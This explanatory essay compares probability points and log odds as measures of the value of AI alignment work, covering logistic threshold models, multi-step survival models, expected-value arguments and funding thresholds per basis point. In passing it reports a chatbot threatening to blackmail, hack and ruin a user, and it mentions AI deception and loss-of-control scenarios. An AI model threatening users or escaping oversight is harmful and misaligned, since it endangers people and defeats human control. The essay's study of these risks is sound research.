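# Probability points and log odds as measures of the value of AI alignment progress

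## Survival probability, odds and log odds

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Many people who do or fund this work think that very capable AI could kill everyone or take control of the future from humans, so they want to know how much a given project improves humanity's chance of survival. They can measure the improvement in probability points or in bits. A probability point is one percentage point of that chance, and it counts the same whether the chance was high or low to begin with. A bit is a doubling of the odds. The choice of unit matters little when the outcome is in real doubt, but it matters enormously to someone who thinks survival is very unlikely. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's earliest and most pessimistic researchers, proposed counting in bits for that situation.

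### Alignment work and survival

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda, defines alignment as creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values. A system that falls short is misaligned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a mild case in which an early version of a leading chatbot told a user that it could blackmail, hack and ruin them, which nobody had intended.

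The larger worry is about systems more capable than the people who oversee them. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), a strategy statement from one of the main AI developers, compares overseeing such systems to a novice judging a grandmaster's chess. The novice has little hope of spotting the grandmaster's bad moves, and humans would have the same difficulty checking the work of a much more competent AI. Alignment researchers therefore work on training methods that make systems honest and harmless, and on ways to find out whether those methods worked.

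Survival means that humanity comes through the arrival of very capable AI without extinction or permanent loss of control, and the survival probability is the chance of this. The International AI Safety Report defines loss of control more broadly, as scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Of these, only the scenarios in which regaining control is impossible count here as failures to survive. Such a failure need not kill anyone. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) points out that it could instead lock humanity indefinitely into a dystopia or a world in which humans no longer matter.

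Other writers define survival differently. *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, counts extinction, near-extinction and the loss of meaningful human choice as failures to survive, but not a future in which AI merely holds political power. It notes that a stricter definition of doom has a lower probability. Two authors can therefore have the same expectations about the future and still publish different survival probabilities.

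Both units measure a piece of work's effect on humanity's survival, whether or not that effect comes through alignment. Cappelen and colleagues describe four ways in which humanity might survive: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, governments ban the research, the goals of powerful systems keep them from destroying humanity, or people reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Only the third is alignment in the ordinary sense. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) warns that even successful alignment is not a complete technical solution to the risks of AI.

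### Odds and bits

Write p for the probability of survival. The odds are the chance of survival divided by the chance of failure:

odds = p / (1 − p)

At a survival probability of 80% there are four chances of survival for every chance of failure, so the odds are 4. To get back from odds to probability:

p = odds / (1 + odds)

The log odds are the logarithm of the odds. In base 2 the unit is the bit:

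log odds = log₂( p / (1 − p) )

and, writing L for the log odds, the way back is

p = 1 / (1 + 2^(−L))

Adding one bit to the log odds doubles the odds. Even odds are 0 bits, 80% is +2 bits and 20% is −2 bits. (Some authors use natural logarithms instead. This changes the size of the unit and nothing else.)

Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online explanation of log odds for beginners, starts with a probability of 50% and doubles the odds five times. The probability rises to 67%, 80%, 89%, 94% and 97%, by a smaller amount each time. Halving the odds five times instead lowers it from 50% to 33%, 20%, 11%, 6% and 3%. Each doubling or halving is the same distance on the log-odds scale, one bit. Probabilities of exactly 0% and 100% are infinitely far away on this scale.

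Log odds stretch the regions near 0% and 100%. A chance of 1% and a chance of one in a million differ by roughly one probability point, and 11% and 10% also differ by one. Arbital gives the first gap as 13.3 bits and the second as 0.15 bits.

In Arbital's discussion of evidence, a bit measures how far an observation should move someone's belief. A bit of survival uses the same arithmetic, but measures how far work raises the odds of survival above what they would have been without it. If a researcher learns that alignment is easier than she had feared, her estimate of survival rises by some number of bits, but learning this need not have made anyone safer.

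Here is what one bit adds from different starting points.

| Survival probability before | Log odds before | Survival probability after one more bit | Gain in probability points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | −9.96 | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 1% | −6.63 | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| 10% | −3.17 | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 0 | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 90% | +3.17 | 94.7% | 4.7 |
| 99% | +6.63 | 99.5% | 0.5 |

In general, one bit raises a probability p to 2p / (1 + p). One bit adds the most when it raises p from about 41% to about 59%, a gain of 17.2 percentage points. That is about 170 times the gain from one bit starting at 0.1%.

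One bit doubles the odds of survival. For small probabilities, this nearly doubles the probability too, because 1 − p is close to 1 and the odds almost equal the probability. Going from 0.1% to 0.2% is within a fraction of a percent of one bit. At higher probabilities, doubling the probability takes more than one bit: 1.17 bits from 10% to 20%, 1.58 from 25% to 50%, and 2.6 from 40% to 80%. The odds can keep doubling even after the probability passes 50% and can no longer double.

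A project that raises the probability of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% adds 0.1 probability points and about one bit of log odds. Either could be taken as the measure of the project's value.

### Easy, middling and hard worlds

Nobody knows how difficult alignment will be, and much of the disagreement over how to value alignment work is about how to deal with that uncertainty. Anthropic divided the possibilities into three scenarios. In the optimistic scenario, techniques that already existed in 2023, such as training a model on human ratings of its answers, are largely sufficient. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is a real possibility, and avoiding it takes substantial scientific and engineering effort. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system that is broadly more capable than humans, and the only safe course is not to build it.

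Sammy Martin's *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023) divides the same range into finer levels, according to which technique would be enough. At level 2, careful training on human feedback is enough. At level 6, overseers also have to inspect a system's internal processes for signs of deception, because good behaviour no longer shows that the system is aligned. At level 10, alignment is impossible in principle. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, used a looser scale in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), running from building a steam engine through the Apollo programme to settling P versus NP, a famous open problem in mathematics. He thought it still very possible that alignment is about as hard as Apollo, and was somewhat sceptical that it is as hard as P versus NP. Like most people who think about the question, he spread his belief over the scale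 instead of picking one point.

These scales grade technical difficulty. To compare measures of value, what one needs to know about each possible world is how likely survival is there and whether more work would change that:

- In an *easy world*, survival is very likely even if nobody does any more work.
- In a *middling world*, success is in real doubt and more work could tip it.
- In a *hard world*, alignment is so difficult that survival is very unlikely even with much more work.

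The match with the technical scales is loose. If alignment is impossible but governments could realistically be brought to stop the dangerous research, survival is in doubt and effort might change the outcome, so the world is a middling one for anyone working on such a ban. People also disagree about where the actual world falls. The essay *Success without dignity* places it in the zone where many outcomes are possible and marginal effort is therefore most valuable.

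A 50% probability of survival can describe a world where the outcome is still open, or one where it is mostly settled but we don't know which way. *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-run effects of AI, illustrates this with a campaign for a city bill. In one version, the council members are undecided and will vote on their own judgment. In the other, the mayor has already decided and most members will follow, but the campaigner doesn't know which way the mayor went. The campaigner gives the bill even odds in both versions, but lobbying the members looks far more useful when they are undecided.

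Forethought's authors imagine rerunning present-day civilisation very many times, with tiny changes at the start, and counting the share of runs in which humanity survives. That share is the chance of survival within a world, and uncertainty about the share is uncertainty about which world we are in. They stress that someone with a 50% credence (degree of belief) in survival need not think that half of the reruns would end well. The true share might be close to 0 or close to 1, and they think it quite likely that the outcome is more settled in advance than a 50% chance would suggest.

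The pooled survival probability is the average of the survival probabilities in different possible worlds, weighted by one's credence in each world. This average loses a lot of information. Suppose Ada is confident that the chance of survival in the actual world is 50%, while Ben is sure that it is either 1% or 99% and finds the two equally plausible. Both have a pooled survival probability of 50%. For Ada, a project that adds one bit whichever world is actual raises the probability of survival from 50% to 66.7%. For Ben, the same project raises it either from 1% to 2% or from 99% to 99.5%, an average gain of about 0.7 points. His pooled probability rises from 50% to 50.7%, which is only 0.04 bits, although the project adds a full bit in every world he considers possible. Anyone who credits a project with a bit therefore needs to specify whether they mean the probability within a world or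 the pooled probability.

### What a measure of progress is for

People want at least three things from a unit of progress, and it is not obvious that one unit can supply them all.

A funder looking back on a year of research would like to record how much it achieved, ideally in a number that colleagues with quite different views of the overall danger could accept. The unit has to track the work and depend as little as possible on who records it. It does not have to be enough to decide whether the work was worth its cost.

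A unit can also be used to give researchers credit and so motivate them. Researchers who believe that survival is very unlikely may find it hard to carry on if the value of every result they produce rounds to zero. A unit can work well for this purpose if people who try to earn more of it behave sensibly, whether or not it measures the value of their work, much as a teacher can mark for effort without claiming that the marks measure knowledge.

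The most demanding use of a unit is choosing between actions, such as where to send the next researcher or the next million dollars. This requires equal amounts of the unit to be equally valuable. Howes, in *Defence from extinction and log-odds* (2020), asked for a scale of extinction risk on which each step down deserves the same resources as the one before, but was unsure whether to expect one. Suppose one intervention halves the probability of extinction from 50% to 25%, and another halves it from 1% to 0.5%. If survival brings a single fixed payoff, the first intervention is worth fifty times as much as the second. But if the figures are yearly rates and the halving is permanent, the expected time until extinction grows by 1/p years, where p is the old rate. That is 2 years at 50% and 100 years at 1%, so the ranking reverses. Howes had doubts about the yearly model, and the arrival of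 very capable AI does look more like a one-time risk than a yearly one, which supports using the fixed payoff. Still, the example shows that the value of a step on any scale depends on what survival brings.

Points and bits often agree about which action is better. Log odds rise whenever probability rises, so both units rank guaranteed gains from the same starting probability in the same order. They can disagree when the gains occur in different worlds. Suppose a researcher gives equal credence to a hard world with a survival probability of 0.1% and a middling world at 50%. She can spend the year on a project that would add one bit in the hard world and nothing in the middling one, or on a project that would add half a bit in the middling world and nothing in the hard one. The hard-world project is twice as good in bits but about 86 times worse in points, because it would add only 0.1 points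 in the hard world, while the other project would add 8.6 points in the middling one.

Someone who would use bits to decide that case needs a reason to treat each bit as equally valuable, and no such reason follows from the mathematics alone. As Howes notes, log odds are not the only way to map the range from 0 to 1 onto the whole number line, and they seem to be popular mostly because they are convenient. The usual reason for treating bits as equally valuable comes from a model of alignment in which the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve as the work progresses.

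## The logistic success curve

A logistic success curve plots the probability of success against progress. It is steepest at 50% and nearly flat when success is very unlikely or almost certain. With log odds on the vertical axis, the curve becomes a straight line, so equal amounts of progress add equal numbers of bits. The name comes from *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Yudkowsky's 2017 dialogue for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In 2022, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a reason to expect alignment to follow such a curve. He sketched a two-sentence model in the comments under Yudkowsky's proposal to count in bits.

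### Christiano's threshold model

Christiano supposed that alignment succeeds if the quality of the research exceeds some threshold. Nobody can know this quality in advance, so Christiano modelled it with a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped like a normal distribution but has somewhat heavier tails. Extra research moves the distribution upwards without changing its shape.

Write m for the mean quality, T for the threshold and s for the scale of the distribution, which sets its width. Suppose also that survival depends entirely on alignment. The chance that quality ends up above the threshold is then

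p = 1 / (1 + e^((T − m)/s))

and the chance of failure is the rest:

1 − p = e^((T − m)/s) / (1 + e^((T − m)/s))

Dividing one by the other cancels the denominators and leaves the odds:

p / (1 − p) = e^((m − T)/s)

Taking the logarithm in base 2 gives

log odds = (m − T) / (s ln 2) ≈ 1.44 (m − T) / s

The threshold is only a subtracted constant in the log odds, so raising m by one unit adds 1.44/s bits wherever the threshold lies. Gaining one bit always takes a quality increase of 0.69 scale units.

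Suppose an optimist thinks the threshold is at the mean, while a pessimist thinks it is 7 scale units higher. The optimist's survival probability is 50% and the pessimist's is 0.09%. A research programme then raises the mean by 0.7 scale units, which takes the optimist to 66.8% and the pessimist to 0.18%. The optimist's gain is about 180 times as large in probability points, but both gain 1.01 bits of log odds. They can therefore agree on how much the programme achieved despite disagreeing about the threshold, as long as they agree on the width of the distribution and on how far the programme moved it.

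The same formula gives the gain in probability. Differentiating p with respect to m yields

dp/dm = p(1 − p) / s

The product p(1 − p) is 0.25 at a survival probability of 50%, about 0.01 at 1% and about 0.001 at 0.1%. So the same small improvement in quality adds about 25 times as many probability points at 50% as at 1%, and about 250 times as many as at 0.1%.

The gain in probability points is largest in middling worlds, and this result depends little on the logistic assumption. For any distribution of quality, the gain in probability from a small shift is proportional to the height of the distribution at the threshold, and any symmetric distribution with a single peak is highest in the middle. The constant gain in bits does require a logistic distribution, because log odds rise linearly with m only if p is a logistic function of m.

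Christiano's result also holds only if research moves the mean without changing the width. Some projects might instead widen the curve without moving the mean, such as a gamble on an unusual approach that will probably fail. Doubling the width takes the pessimist from 0.09% to 2.9%, a gain of about five bits. It leaves the optimist at 50%, and would take someone who started at 80% down to 66.7%, a loss of one bit. People who disagree about the threshold will therefore also disagree about how many bits such a project is worth, and even about whether it helps.

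The derivation holds the threshold fixed and treats only the quality of the research as uncertain. Most people are at least as uncertain about the difficulty of alignment. Their pooled survival probability depends on their credence distribution over the gap between quality and threshold, which need not be logistic. Suppose someone knows how good the research will be but gives equal credence to every threshold between 0 and 100 units of quality. Each extra unit then clears another hundredth of the possible thresholds and adds exactly one probability point, so probability points are the natural scale of progress for this person. In bits, the same unit is worth about 1 when it raises the probability from 1% to 2%, but only 0.06 when it raises it from 50% to 51%.

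### If quality is not logistic

If research quality is the sum of many small independent contributions, a normal distribution is a more obvious guess than a logistic one. Raising the mean by 0.1 standard deviations then adds 0.23 bits when the mean starts at the threshold, 0.47 bits when it starts three standard deviations below, and 0.74 bits when it starts five below. Far from the threshold, the gain grows roughly in proportion to the distance. A pessimist who assumes a normal distribution should therefore credit a given improvement with more bits than an optimist does.

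If success depends on rare breakthroughs, quality may have a heavy-tailed distribution instead. An extreme case is the Cauchy distribution, which has no mean, so research is modelled as shifting its median. A shift of 0.1 scale units adds 0.18 bits when the median is at the threshold, but only 0.005 bits when it is thirty units below, even though the chance of success there is still 1.1%. The tails are so heavy that about half of the outcomes at least thirty units above the median are also at least sixty units above it. When the median is that far below the threshold, success requires a huge breakthrough, and a slightly better starting point hardly changes the chance of success.

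The table shows how much quality must improve to gain one bit from different starting probabilities. The units differ between rows, so values are comparable only within a row.

| Distribution of quality | Starting from 50% | Starting from 1% | Starting from 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal (standard deviations) | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Logistic (scale units) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Cauchy (scale units) | 0.58 | 15.8 | 159 |

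Under the Cauchy distribution, gaining a bit takes about 275 times as much progress starting from 0.1% as from 50%. The bit also adds far fewer probability points at 0.1%, so work in a hard world looks even worse than it does under the logistic model.

Statisticians face the same choice of curve whenever they model yes-or-no outcomes. As Koenker and Yoon explain in *Parametric Links for Binary Choice Models* (2006), each curve corresponds to a distribution for a hidden variable that has to pass a threshold, as in Christiano's model. They wrote the paper to show that the choice of curve can matter. Many researchers had concluded that it never does, because the logistic and normal curves are similar enough to use almost interchangeably. In Koenker and Yoon's simulations with 500 observations from a Cauchy model, the worst error in the success probabilities averaged 19 percentage points when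 they fitted a normal curve, against 5.5 when they fitted a Cauchy curve. They suggest that at least 500 observations are needed for a realistic hope of telling such tails apart, whereas the arrival of very capable AI will provide one. Even with 500, their test told the Cauchy distribution from a somewhat lighter-tailed one only about half the time.

### Survival by luck and impossible problems

Humanity might survive even if alignment research fails. Good behaviour might come more or less free with ordinary training, or scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. Write f for the chance of surviving by luck of this kind and r for the chance that the research succeeds. If the two are independent,

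p = f + (1 − f) r

The curve now has a floor at f. With a floor of 1%, a project that doubles r from 0.01% to 0.02% gains about one bit on the research problem, but it raises the survival probability only from 1.0099% to 1.0198%, or 0.014 bits. The project looks nearly as worthless in bits as it does in probability points. A pessimist who wants to credit a project with a full bit of survival has to believe that research accounts for most of the small chance that remains.

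Exam designers routinely deal with floors because people can guess the answers to multiple-choice questions. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), which uses exam statistics to analyse tests of AI systems, notes that the richer statistical models include properties of a question such as how easily its answer can be guessed.

If no alignment technique could ever work, the curve is flat at zero, and more research adds neither points nor bits. Few people are certain of this. Someone who thinks the problem has a 20% chance of being solvable, and who ignores luck, has a pooled survival probability of 0.2 × r, where r is the probability of success if the problem is solvable. The pooled probability therefore cannot exceed 20%. Suppose a project adds one bit to r. When r starts at 1%, the project adds 0.99 bits to the pooled probability, so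 the possibility that the problem is impossible barely reduces the gain in bits. When r starts at 50%, the project adds only 0.47 bits, and at 90% only 0.09, because most of the remaining danger lies in worlds where research cannot help.

### When several things must all go right

Many people who expect failure don't picture a single threshold. They think that several things all have to go right: researchers have to find a technique that works, the leading developers have to use it, and nobody else can be allowed to build a dangerous system first. If these steps are independent, their probabilities multiply:

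p = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

log₂ p = log₂ p₁ + log₂ p₂ + … + log₂ pₙ

Doubling the probability of any step doubles the probability of survival and adds exactly 1 to log₂ p, however bad the other steps look. This resembles the result of the threshold model, because people can agree on the value of an improvement while disagreeing about everything else. But the natural scale here is log probability, and the two scales are related by

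log odds = log₂ p − log₂(1 − p)

Howes worked through this algebra for a model of extinction in which a disaster has to start, scale up, and then kill the survivors. When the probability of extinction is small, its log odds are almost equal to the sum of the logs of the three stages' probabilities. The difference is 0.0014 bits at a probability of 0.1%, 0.15 bits at 10%, and 1 bit at 50%.

Suppose success takes five steps, each with a probability of 25%, so the overall probability of success is about 0.1%. Raising one step to 50% doubles this to 0.2%, a gain of one unit of log probability (base 2) and almost exactly one bit of log odds. If each step instead has a probability of 80%, the overall probability is 33%, and solving one step completely raises it to 41%. This is a gain of 0.32 units of log probability but 0.51 bits of log odds. The model of multiplied steps gives no reason to prefer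 the figure in bits in this second case.

Each step can also contribute only a limited amount, a constraint the threshold model lacks. Improving a step that is already at 90% can raise the survival probability by at most 11% in relative terms. Work that improves every step at once does much better. If each of the five steps gains one bit, going from 25% to 40%, the survival probability rises from 0.1% to 1%, a gain of 3.4 bits.

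If humanity instead needs only one of several independent safeguards to hold, the probabilities of failure multiply, so halving the failure rate of any safeguard halves the overall risk. Log odds track this reduction well when survival is likely, because they are then almost equal to minus the logarithm of the risk, but badly when survival is unlikely. With four independent routes to survival at 0.1% each, doubling the chance of one route raises the total only from 0.4% to 0.5%, or 0.32 bits, because the other three routes still contribute 0.3%.

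### What supports a logistic curve

The logit, the function that turns a probability into log odds, is popular with statisticians largely because it simplifies the mathematics of yes-or-no outcomes. Howes quotes the sociologist Paul Allison as saying that this does not make it more likely to be realistic. The logit also has no simple connection with halving a probability. It puts certainty infinitely far away, which a scale with equal steps for every halving cannot do, because the step from 100% to 50% would have to be the same length as the step from 50% to 25%.

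*Four Reasons To Use Logit* (Zorn 2016) argues for the logistic model as a way to fit data. The most relevant reason here is the principle of maximum entropy. Under this principle, an analyst with no theory of the hidden variable should choose the model that assumes the least beyond what is known, which for yes-or-no outcomes is the logistic model. Applied to the quality of research, though, the principle can lead to the normal distribution instead, because that has the maximum entropy when only the mean and variance are known. Zorn also quotes the statistician Joseph Berkson, who coined the word "logit" and defended its use, but denied that the logistic curve had to be the physical law behind every S-shaped relationship.

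Chess ratings show what good evidence for a logistic curve looks like. In the usual formula, an advantage of 400 rating points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, if a draw counts as half a win. An advantage of about 120 points doubles the odds, which is one bit, whether the players are beginners or masters. Arpad Elo, who devised the ratings, assumed that performance was normally distributed. Later analyses found that weaker players beat stronger ones more often than this predicts, and many rating systems changed to the logistic curve. The data could show which curve fit better because players face opponents of many strengths and an enormous number of games are on record.

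Item response theory, which is used to analyze exam results, uses almost the same model as Christiano's. The probability of a correct answer is often a logistic function of the person's ability minus the question's difficulty. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026), which applies the theory to AI systems, describes the simplest version, the Rasch model, in which every question's curve has the same slope. A common extension lets the slope vary between questions, so a unit of ability no longer adds the same number of bits on every question.

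*Artificiality's First Exam* also notes that the choice of scale for a hidden quantity such as ability is arbitrary. This is a serious problem for alignment research, which has a single threshold that nobody can see. With only one threshold, anyone can turn any smoothly rising success curve into a logistic one by stretching the quality scale in the right places. The model makes a prediction only if the same scale works for many thresholds, such as the questions on an exam or the opponents in chess, or if quality can be measured independently, for example in years of research.

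*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) fits a logistic curve to the success rates of AI agents, measuring a task's difficulty by the logarithm of the time a human would need, and reports a fairly good fit. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded half the time on 59-minute tasks and 80% of the time on 15-minute tasks. The longer tasks are about two doublings longer, and the success rate falls from +2 bits (80%) to 0 bits (50%), so each doubling of task length lowered the log odds of success by about one bit. If alignment research followed a similar pattern, with quality rising as the logarithm of effort, each doubling of effort would add a constant number of bits, and each extra researcher would add fewer than the one before.

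The right curve is hard to identify from the same data. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord found that a model in which agents must complete a long series of steps, with a constant chance of failing at each, fits about as well as the logistic curve. In that model, doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. Hamilton (2026) then fitted a more flexible curve, which allows the failure rate to change during a task, and found that it fit better than the logistic curve for seven AI models and worse for seven others. The estimated failure rate fell as tasks went on. This persuaded Ord to give up the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). But Zhao (2026) showed in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that even if every task has a constant failure rate, averaging over tasks with different rates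 can produce an exactly logistic curve, provided the curve is not too steep. To distinguish these possibilities, Zhao had to use repeated runs of the same tasks and assumptions that the data could not verify.

The curves disagree rapidly more as the success rate moves away from 50%. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, compares about a dozen ways of fitting the data. For Claude Opus 4.6, then the strongest model on the list, reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and by a factor of 2 in the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. At 99%, according to Ord, Hamilton's curve gives a task length only a twentieth of the logistic curve's, and the data do not show which is right.

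METR did find one result that favours Christiano's model. A logistic curve with the same slope for every AI model predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than one with a separate slope for each, and equal slopes make a unit of ability worth the same number of bits everywhere. The evidence is weak, because estimating separate slopes from a limited set of tasks adds noise, and a shared slope can predict better for that reason alone. The comparison also assumes that one number can describe an AI system's abilities. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which uses an S-shaped curve to place AI models and tests on a common scale, makes this assumption for simplicity and acknowledges that it is false. Alignment research, with its many loosely connected approaches, is unlikely to fit on a single scale any better.

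Nobody has comparable data for alignment itself. The strongest support for the logistic curve there is that many kinds of success follow an S-shape, and that most candidate curves look alike between about 20% and 80%. But in that range each bit is worth between 11 and 17 probability points, so the choice of unit matters little. The case for bits depends on the shape of the curve at 1% or 0.1%. Gaining a bit there takes less progress than at 50% under a normal distribution, and tens or hundreds of times more under a Cauchy distribution.

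## Valuing work by probability points

The case for probability points is an expected-value calculation. Suppose survival has value V and failure has value zero. If the survival probability is p, the expected value of the future is pV. An action that raises the probability by d raises the expected value to (p + d)V, a gain of dV that does not depend on p. Going from 0.1% to 0.2% is therefore worth exactly as much as going from 50% to 50.1%, although the first change is about 170 times as large in bits of log odds.

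Anyone who accepts the calculation has to accept that the best action is the one with the highest expected value, so that a one-in-a-thousand chance of V is worth a thousandth of V. They also have to treat V as fixed: the same whether survival was likely or a near miracle, and the same however humanity managed it. (Nothing hangs on failure being worth zero. If it has some other value F, the gain is d(V − F).)

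Probability points are easy to use when we are unsure which possible world we are in. Averaging the gains across the possible worlds gives the same figure as averaging the probabilities before and after the work and taking the difference. When Ben measured the gains in bits, the two methods gave very different answers.

The calculation is also not biased against hard worlds, since a point gained there counts in full. Work in a hard world looks less valuable only because the same progress adds fewer points there.

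The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned this kind of reasoning into a rule of thumb called maxipok. Someone pursuing the impartial good, he wrote in a passage quoted in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, "should seek to maximize the probability of an 'OK outcome'". An OK outcome is any that avoids existential catastrophe, which Bostrom defines as premature extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. His earlier essay *Astronomical Waste* went further, but only for utilitarians who are neutral about risk and count the total welfare of everyone who will ever live. For them, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

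Maxipok only ranks actions by the points they add. To decide whether 0.1 points are worth a billion dollars or a career, one also needs a figure for V.

### Mr. Topaz and triage

In the 2017 MIRI dialogue on the logistic success curve, Yudkowsky used a calculation in probability points to argue for giving up on hopeless projects. Amber, one of the two speakers, has invested in a startup building drones to buy and sell goods in countries with poor markets. She worries that people will trick the drones into handing over money. Mr. Topaz, who runs the startup, isn't worried and would resent being told he should be. Amber asks Coral, a security expert, to advise him anyway, because raising the chance of secure drones from 0% to 10% would be worth a lot to those countries.

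Coral replies that hard work doesn't simply add ten percentage points to a project's chance of success. The odds against Mr. Topaz are more like 1,000,000 to 1, and a few very tactful tips might improve them to 200,000 to 1. If his project had a 15% chance, it could make sense to look for ways to raise that to 30% or 80%.

| Change in the chance of success | Odds multiplied by | Gain in bits | Gain in probability points |
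| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coral's tips: 1,000,000:1 against to 200,000:1 against | 5 | 2.3 | 0.0004 |
| Better project: 15% to 30% | 2.4 | 1.3 | 15 |
| Better project: 15% to 80% | 22.7 | 4.5 | 65 |
| Amber's hope: 1,000,000:1 against to a 10% chance | 111,111 | 16.8 | 10 |

The tips add more bits than the move from 15% to 30%, but 37,500 times fewer probability points. Coral concludes that people have to triage their efforts and give up on what they cannot save. In 2017, Yudkowsky used the curve to explain why effort achieves so little in a hopeless case, and he treated the small gain in probability points as a reason to put the effort elsewhere.

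Triage makes sense only if there is something better to do. Coral suggests a rival drone company led by someone who understands security, but doubts that Amber could recognise such a person. Very capable AI can arrive only once, so humanity has no second attempt to fall back on, but a researcher can still choose among projects that might affect how that arrival goes.

The figure of 0.0004 points also assumes that no further improvements follow the tips. Suppose Amber could find eight improvements, each multiplying the odds of success by five. The first would add 0.0004 points and the eighth about 21, and all eight would bring the chance of success to 28%. Someone who considered only the first improvement's points would never start. Coral doesn't think Amber can find such a series, because the trouble is the man in charge and Amber can't replace him. A pessimist about alignment who wants to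 triage in the same way needs a similar reason to think that the next few bits of progress won't follow.

### Small gains and large stakes

A gain of very few points can be worth a great deal if V is large enough. The drones put money and goods at risk, but if the lives of all eight billion people had depended on Mr. Topaz, Coral's tips would have saved 32,000 lives in expectation.

Raising humanity's chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% would save eight million people in expectation, counting only those alive now. Saving a life through the charities that GiveWell recommends costs roughly $5,000, and at that rate the increase is worth $40 billion. *How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off against a 0.01%* (2021) is a question posted on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to find the most effective ways of doing good). One respondent used the same method with a population of seven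 billion and got $3.5 billion for each 0.01 percentage points.

Governments value lives much more highly than this. US regulators generally value a life at about $10 million. From that figure, the economist Charles Jones calculates in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of US output per head. If the risk is spread over two decades, spending 5% of GDP a year on reducing it could be justified, depending on how well the spending works. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), in an article about the argument, stresses that a probability of catastrophe as low as 1% is enough. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, also conclude that standard cost-benefit analysis can make the case for preventing catastrophes without longtermism, the view that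 effects on the far future should weigh heavily in decisions today. On Jones's figures, a 0.1-point reduction in risk would be worth $10,000 to each person, though this doesn't show that anyone can buy one at that price.

If future people count too, V becomes enormous. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, an online essay, calculates that if humanity's descendants settle only the Milky Way, a millionth of the future is about 300,000 star systems. With V that large, almost any gain in probability points is worth more than almost any other use of the same effort.

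Many people distrust conclusions of this kind and call them Pascal's muggings, meaning demands to give something up for a tiny chance of an enormous payoff. Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, explains that the relevant probability is the chance that one's own action prevents an AI catastrophe. This chance can be tiny however likely the catastrophe is, so those who reply that the probability of catastrophe is not tiny have not answered the objection. The chance of prevention is d, which is especially small for a pessimist.

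A small d does not by itself make an action foolish. *Most\* small probabilities aren’t pascalian* gives the example of aviation, where the chance that an engine failure makes a flight crash fatally is at most about one in a million. Each safety measure removes only part of this risk, yet most people admire a pilot who practises diligently for emergencies that will probably never happen. The comparison is limited, because airlines make millions of flights a year and have accident records to show what their precautions achieve, while nobody has a record of averted AI catastrophes.

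Large stakes may persuade a funder or a government but not an individual. If 350 researchers together double the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2%, an average member of the group has about a 1 in 350,000 chance of making the difference. She may have given up a career she would have enjoyed more, during what she believes are the last ten years of her life, to raise her family's chance of survival by 0.0003 points. If she gives full weight to the 23,000 strangers she saves in expectation, the work is well worth it. If she mostly cares about the people around her, she can do the same arithmetic correctly and conclude that it isn't. Evidence that survival is more likely than she thinks would give her a better reason to take the job than a larger V would.

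Pessimism also makes some of her other options less valuable. A commenter on *Thresholds 1*, a discussion of funding by the charity evaluator SoGive, points out that a child saved by a health charity would normally gain about 40 years. If everyone has only five years left, the child gains five, and the charity has to save each child for an eighth of the money to do as much good per dollar. So someone who rejects alignment work because survival is unlikely shouldn't compare it with the usual figures for other charities.

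### What a point costs

Estimates of the effect of alignment work usually use units smaller than a point. A basis point is 0.01 points. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe, or 0.0001 points, so a basis point is 100 microdooms. NunoSempere (2026), in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, notes that a randomised trial is impossible because it would require several copies of the world. All the published figures are therefore based on guesses.

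Linch, who posted the 2021 question, suggested that effective altruists should be willing to pay between $100 million and $1 billion per basis point. Linch worked backwards from a project that people had gradually become willing to fund, then adjusted for personal optimism about the project and for money that might arrive later. A friend got somewhat lower figures by dividing all available money by the remaining risk and applying a discount. In 2022 Linch added a warning that the range was off the cuff, and worried that other people would base large decisions on it. SoGive quoted the warning and tentatively proposed a threshold of £750 million per basis point, the median of the answers it had collected from Linch's question and a related discussion.

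These are estimates of what funders should be willing to pay, which is different from what survival is worth. NunoSempere explains the difference with headphones. A good pair was worth at least $6,000 to him in health and productivity, but he would be silly to pay that when excellent ones cost under $500. Similarly, a basis point may be worth billions of dollars in lives, but a funder should refuse to pay billions for one if someone else offers one for a few million.

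He estimated the actual price by dividing the past cost of the AI safety field by the risk it has removed. He assumed that 300 to 10,000 people had worked for an average of 3 to 7 years each, at $70,000 to $150,000 per person per year, and had reduced the risk by a total of 0.01 to 2 points. The result is between $1.8 million and $1.25 billion per basis point, with a median of about $27 million.

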